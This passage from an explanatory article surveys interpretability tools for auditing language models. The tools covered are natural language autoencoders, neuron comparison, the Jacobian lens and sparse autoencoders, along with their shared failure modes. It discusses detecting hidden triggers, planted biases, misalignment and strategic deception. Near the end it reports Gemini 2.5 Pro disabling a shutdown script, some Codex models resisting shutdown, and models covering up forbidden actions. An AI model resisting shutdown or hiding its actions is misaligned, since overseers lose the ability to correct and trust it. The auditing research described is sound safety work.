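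However, the NLA had an advantage because the team had built it from copies of the audited model, so its weights contained some information about the fictitious paper. It might have mentioned reward models because of that information rather than what the activation contained. NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention them, which is some evidence that the activation matters. Another check would be to apply the same NLA to activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it should not mention the biases.

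The choice of layer is a risk. The team picked one where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that information. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a bias they had already noticed to its cause.

Searching the training data remained a strong alternative. Agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the synthetic documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. NLAs did not help these agents further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly looked there. NLAs improved those agents' results.

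### Neurons and the Jacobian lens

Neurons need no dictionary, so they avoid a different set of errors. Shone and Dunlap tested them for safety work in November 2026, in the second part of their study. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search looked for useful neurons by comparing the passages that activated each neuron, an automatic description of the neuron, and the concepts it added to the model's output.

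Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons therefore look most useful as detectors when labeled examples are scarce. Labeled examples of strategic deception are scarce, but it is also harder to detect than harmful text.

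Neurons also help in an audit because a fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the model it came from, so an auditor can compare each one before and after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in models with hidden triggers, models that had become broadly misaligned, and models that had picked up traits from another model's outputs. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity and found that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

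Neurons can still have misleading descriptions. The automatic description of the neuron that added "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author didn't mention John, because it covered only what activated the neuron. Shone and Dunlap found the connection by looking at the neuron's output with the Jacobian lens.

The Jacobian lens converts an activation into a list of tokens associated with the concepts the activation represents. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another set, here how changes to an activation affect later parts of the model. The lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one matrix for each layer. It doesn't learn a dictionary, so it has no latents to split or absorb.

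Some positions produce very noisy matrices, which can distort the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version of the lens by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. It groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group, and gives little or no weight to groups with poor results. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But the output is still a list of tokens, so the lens may not clearly show an idea that no single token expresses, such as a plan to mislead an evaluator about one test result.

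### Errors the tools share

An auditor gains more from a second tool if it fails on different cases than the first. In the earlier invented example, an SAE detected 43% of deceptive cases. Two tools with this detection rate would together find about 68% of deceptive cases if their failures were independent, but only 43% if they always missed the same ones.

| Tool | How it can miss a concept | How it can mislead an auditor |
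|---|---|---|
| SAE | It has no latent for the concept, or another latent has absorbed the case | Wrong labels |
| Turn-averaged SAE | As for an SAE, and brief signals fade in the average | Wrong labels |
| NLA | The description omits it, or the concept is clear only at another layer | False statements |
| Neurons | The concept is spread over many neurons | Incomplete descriptions |
| Jacobian lens | No single token expresses the concept | Unrelated tokens |

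SAEs and NLAs are useful together because their errors differ. An SAE applies a simple calculation to the activation, which leaves little scope for made-up details, but if a latent is mislabeled, the error recurs every time it fires. NLA descriptions can include made-up details, but they can also cover concepts that have no latent, and perhaps information that the model doesn't store as a direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong overall agreement between the two tools, although NLA claims were often more specific than any latent.

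Any tool in the table can fail to report something that is in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger might not be able to describe the trigger, and an NLA built from that model might not be able to either.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. SAE errors were one of its reasons. Nanda and colleagues write that SAEs and similar methods have made limited progress toward that goal at best, and that the methods' approximation error "shows no signs of going away".

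The team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and improved their reconstructions, but could not say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. It learned more from practical tasks, including the tests on harmful requests, where SAE probes transferred worse than linear ones. The size of the error was not the main reason it gave SAE research lower priority. It concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that someone with a clear question does better to build a data set for it. The team remains enthusiastic about testing SAEs in auditing games.

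Its other reasons have little to do with SAEs. Recent models show behavior worth studying directly, such as reward hacking and evaluation awareness, and simple methods often explain it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. To be useful here, an SAE would have had to improve on an explanation that the team could test just by changing the prompt. Some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with such a prompt, so the same explanation may not hold for every model.

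One reader objected that the most important scientific discoveries come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and say that their team disagrees about how many. They also accept that complete reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, but consider it one of several uncertain approaches.

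Anthropic's team explained its own change of priorities on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that present-day safety work increasingly needs interpretability, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what they were "thinking" at the time.

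These reasons would apply even if SAEs had no errors, and they also make both investigation and monitoring necessary. Lindsey wants tools that read a model's activations to catch misbehavior during training and deployment. A missing latent could go unnoticed there too.
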